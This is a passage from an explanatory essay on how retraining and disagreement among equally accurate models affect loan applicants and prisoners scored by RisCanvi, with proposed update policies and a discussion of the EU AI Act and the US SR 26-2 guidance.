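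4. Shift that model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the original average of all the models.
5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the error, then apply it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat with the next pair.

For example, suppose the worse model gives a group of disputed applicants an average default probability of 0.60. In fact 40% of them defaulted, and the average prediction of all the models was 0.44. If the method gives both targets equal weight, the shift is

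½ × (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.44 − 0.60) = −0.18

and the model's average prediction falls to 0.42.

The researchers counted two models as disagreeing about a case when their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced this disagreement by between 90.5% and 99.8%. Its accuracy was at most 0.73% lower than that of simple averaging, and up to 2.58% higher.

These figures measure agreement among 25 models after the method has edited them to make them agree. They don't show whether a lender that drew new records and repeated the process would reach the same consensus, which is what matters to an applicant who returns next year. The method also can't find a bias that all the models share, because it detects only differences between them. Haghighat and colleagues add a separate correction for this, which compares each prediction with the outcomes of similar cases. Used alone,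 it usually reduced accuracy.

A further step, outlier correction, flips the recorded outcome of a training case when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. This can be a problem in decisions about people. For example, a lender's training data could show a default for a borrower who repaid when the models predicted she wouldn't, even though her repayment may be evidence that the models are wrong about people like her.

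### Giving each person the lowest risk score

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disputes in the prisoner's favour. Their lowest-risk policy gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 RisCanvi alternatives assigns. A person counts as a likely reoffender only if all 78 systems predict it. These are the results for the 1,881 people released in 2019:

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
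|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi model in use | 71.5% | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Single new scoring system (average of ten) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

Accuracy is misleading here because predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right about 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which weights both error rates equally, is a better guide. The policy had higher balanced accuracy than the other ways of resolving disputes that the researchers tried, including averaging, random selection and taking the highest score. However, it beat a typical single system by only 0.6 points, the same as the standard deviation between the ten single systems.

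The policy missed about 75 more reoffenders than a single new system did, but wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people. Judged by these errors alone, the policy is better than the single system only if missing one reoffender is less harmful than wrongly flagging about 2.6 people. The policy still missed far fewer reoffenders than the model in use.

Singh and Castillo also appeal to *favor rei*, the principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. Spanish prison law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour, so some doubt is always present. Prisoners usually can't see how the tool calculates their score, which makes it hard for them to show that an equally good system would have scored them lower. The policy works like an automatic appeal on this point. Each assessment also comes from a single scoring system that people can read, which would not be true of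 an average across systems.

Part of the benefit may come from correcting a general tendency to predict too much reoffending. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only known reoffenders, because five years had not yet passed when the test period began, so about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test. Choosing the lowest score brings predictions back down. Raising the threshold of a single system might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't include this in their comparison of policies.

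The result also depends on how many systems are in the collection. Adding a system can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so a large and varied enough collection would give almost everyone a low risk score. The prison service would have to choose the systems before seeing whom they favour.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving people the benefit of the doubt in punitive decisions generally, where the individual is harmed if the risk is overestimated. The principle is harder to apply to a programme that offers extra medical care. It would mean using each patient's highest score, and the programme may not have enough places for everyone who then qualifies. For a lender, approving every disputed applicant would also leave some people with debts they can't repay.

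### Is arbitrariness itself a wrong?

A rejected loan applicant has grounds to complain if she learns that half of the equally accurate models would have approved her. The lender may explain that her income was too low, but it had no better reason to choose the model behind that explanation than one that would have approved her. Haghighat and colleagues cite Black and co-authors, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that when models strongly conflict about a person, they can't be used to make a meaningful decision about that person.

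However, every imperfect model makes mistakes about some people. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that disagreement between models is inherent in training and isn't the provider's failure. Using one model forever would end the variation, but it wouldn't give a refused applicant a better reason for the decision. If the evidence about her is evenly balanced, her complaint may be that the evidence is weak, and a perfectly consistent rule would hide that weakness.

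Variation can even help people. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and Lee for the point that varied outcomes can promote diversity. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the borrowers who would repay. If they all use the same model, 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular good borrower is one in ten billion. The number of wrong refusals is the same either way, but independent errors spread them across more people.

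Real models share many errors, so the benefit would be smaller. Variation also helps borrowers who won't repay. If each of ten lenders independently rejects 80% of them, such a borrower still has an 89% chance of getting a loan from at least one.

This defence of variation applies only where there are several independent decision-makers. A prisoner in Catalonia can't apply to a second prison service, so the defence gives no reason to let a random seed affect the prisoner's assessment. Where lenders compete, each can decide its own cases consistently while using a different model from its rivals. One can therefore object to arbitrary treatment within an institution and still favour diversity between institutions.

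### Reasons and advice after retraining

When a lender refuses a loan, it may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. Retraining can make that advice useless. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, deleting one record changed the lender's tree from refusing people with low incomes to refusing people with a short job tenure.

Suppose the lender uses the first tree to refuse an applicant and tells her she needs a higher income. She moves to a better-paid job and applies again. By then the lender has retrained its tree, and under the new tree it refuses her because she is new in the job. The evidence for this second refusal is weak, since 6 of the 11 past borrowers with a high income and a short tenure repaid their loans.

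Prisoners can have the same experience. In principle, prison staff assess each person with RisCanvi every six months, and 23 of the tool's 43 features can change over time. If one version gives a risk factor five points and the next gives it none, a prisoner who has worked to reduce that factor gets no credit for it. Singh and Castillo recognise this problem but did not have enough data to study it. They note that the periodic evaluations required under the EU's AI Act may make retraining necessary.

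A lender can protect applicants by honouring its advice for a fixed period, such as six months. It would assess returning applicants with both the old and new rules, and approve those who meet the condition it gave them. This may lead to a few more bad loans, but only among people who return within the period.

The lender could also test its advice on retrained models before giving it. If the income cut-off varies between 19,000 and 23,000 across 30 retrained trees, an income of 23,000 would meet the cut-off in all of them. That target is safer but harder to reach, and the applicant might have qualified with 20,000. At a minimum, the lender can date the advice and explain that the conditions may change.

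The reason for the original refusal still applies to the version of the rule that refused the applicant. To answer a later complaint, the lender has to keep that version and the data and settings it used.

### An update policy

A lender can limit unnecessary changes by deciding in advance when a new rule set may replace the old one. One way is to set a change budget, a maximum share of decisions that an update may reverse without special justification. Suppose the budget is 3%, and the lender compares the old and new rules on 1,000 recent loans with known outcomes:

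| | New rules right | New rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules right | 880 | 20 |
| Old rules wrong | 30 | 70 |

The new rules reduce the error rate from 10% to 9%, but they change 50 decisions, or 5%. They correct 30 old mistakes and introduce 20 new ones. If the two rule sets were equally good, a difference of at least ten between these counts would still occur about one time in five. The lender has good reason to keep the old rules, because switching would exceed its budget for an improvement that may not exist.

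With 10,000 loans and the same proportions, the new rules would correct 300 mistakes and introduce 200. A gap of 100 among 500 changed decisions would almost never occur by chance, so the lender could justify going over the budget.

The lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so this comparison can't show whether the new rules are right to approve people whom the old rules refused. The lender could learn more by lending to a small number of these people as a trial.

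Even if a lender limits how many decisions each update can change, the changes can add up. Twelve monthly updates that each change 3% of decisions could together change up to 36%. The lender should therefore compare every new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the last one. It should also check each group of applicants separately, because a 3% change overall could fall mostly on one group.

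The lender shouldn't keep a wrong rule just to stay within the budget. If it finds discrimination, a serious data error or a real change in borrowers' behaviour, it may have to reverse many decisions at once. It can then record the reason and who approved the exception.

Finally, the lender can keep a record of recent applicants whose decisions would change under the new rules. For each applicant, the record would list both decisions, the rules that produced them and any advice the applicant received. The lender could then invite rejected applicants who qualify under the new rules to apply again, and identify those who are relying on advice that no longer holds.

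### What the law requires

The AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on providers, who develop them, rather than on deployers, who use them. The high-risk uses in its Annex III include credit scoring and assessing the risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers how accurate a system is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for "specific persons".

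Neither article mentions disagreement between equally accurate models. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that "specific persons" means individuals, and that giving deployers a tool to calculate conflict ratios is one way to comply. This reading is not settled law. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that separate accuracy figures for men and women are enough. The researchers acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the persons, and that technical standards still in preparation will determine how providers measure performance. They also say their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

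Retraining a model can change who is legally responsible for it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A lender that buys a model and retrains it on its own records therefore needs to determine, before the first update, whether the change counts as substantial.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

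Systems already in use before the new dates come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Those intended for public authorities, which would include RisCanvi, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule doesn't mention retraining. A lender could argue that a tree retrained with the same program keeps its design, but that would be harder to argue if a neural network replaced the tree.

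In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

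SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It probably would not cover a rule that a loan officer wrote from experience, but it could cover the same rule if a complex statistical program learned it from past loans.

The guidance supports parts of the update policy described above. It recommends documentation and continued monitoring, and suggests comparing a model with alternatives. It also recommends that the timing of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. But it defines model risk in terms of financial harm, and sets no limit on how many decisions about customers an update may reverse. A bank could follow the guidance and still refuse a returning applicant who had done what the bank's last letter advised.
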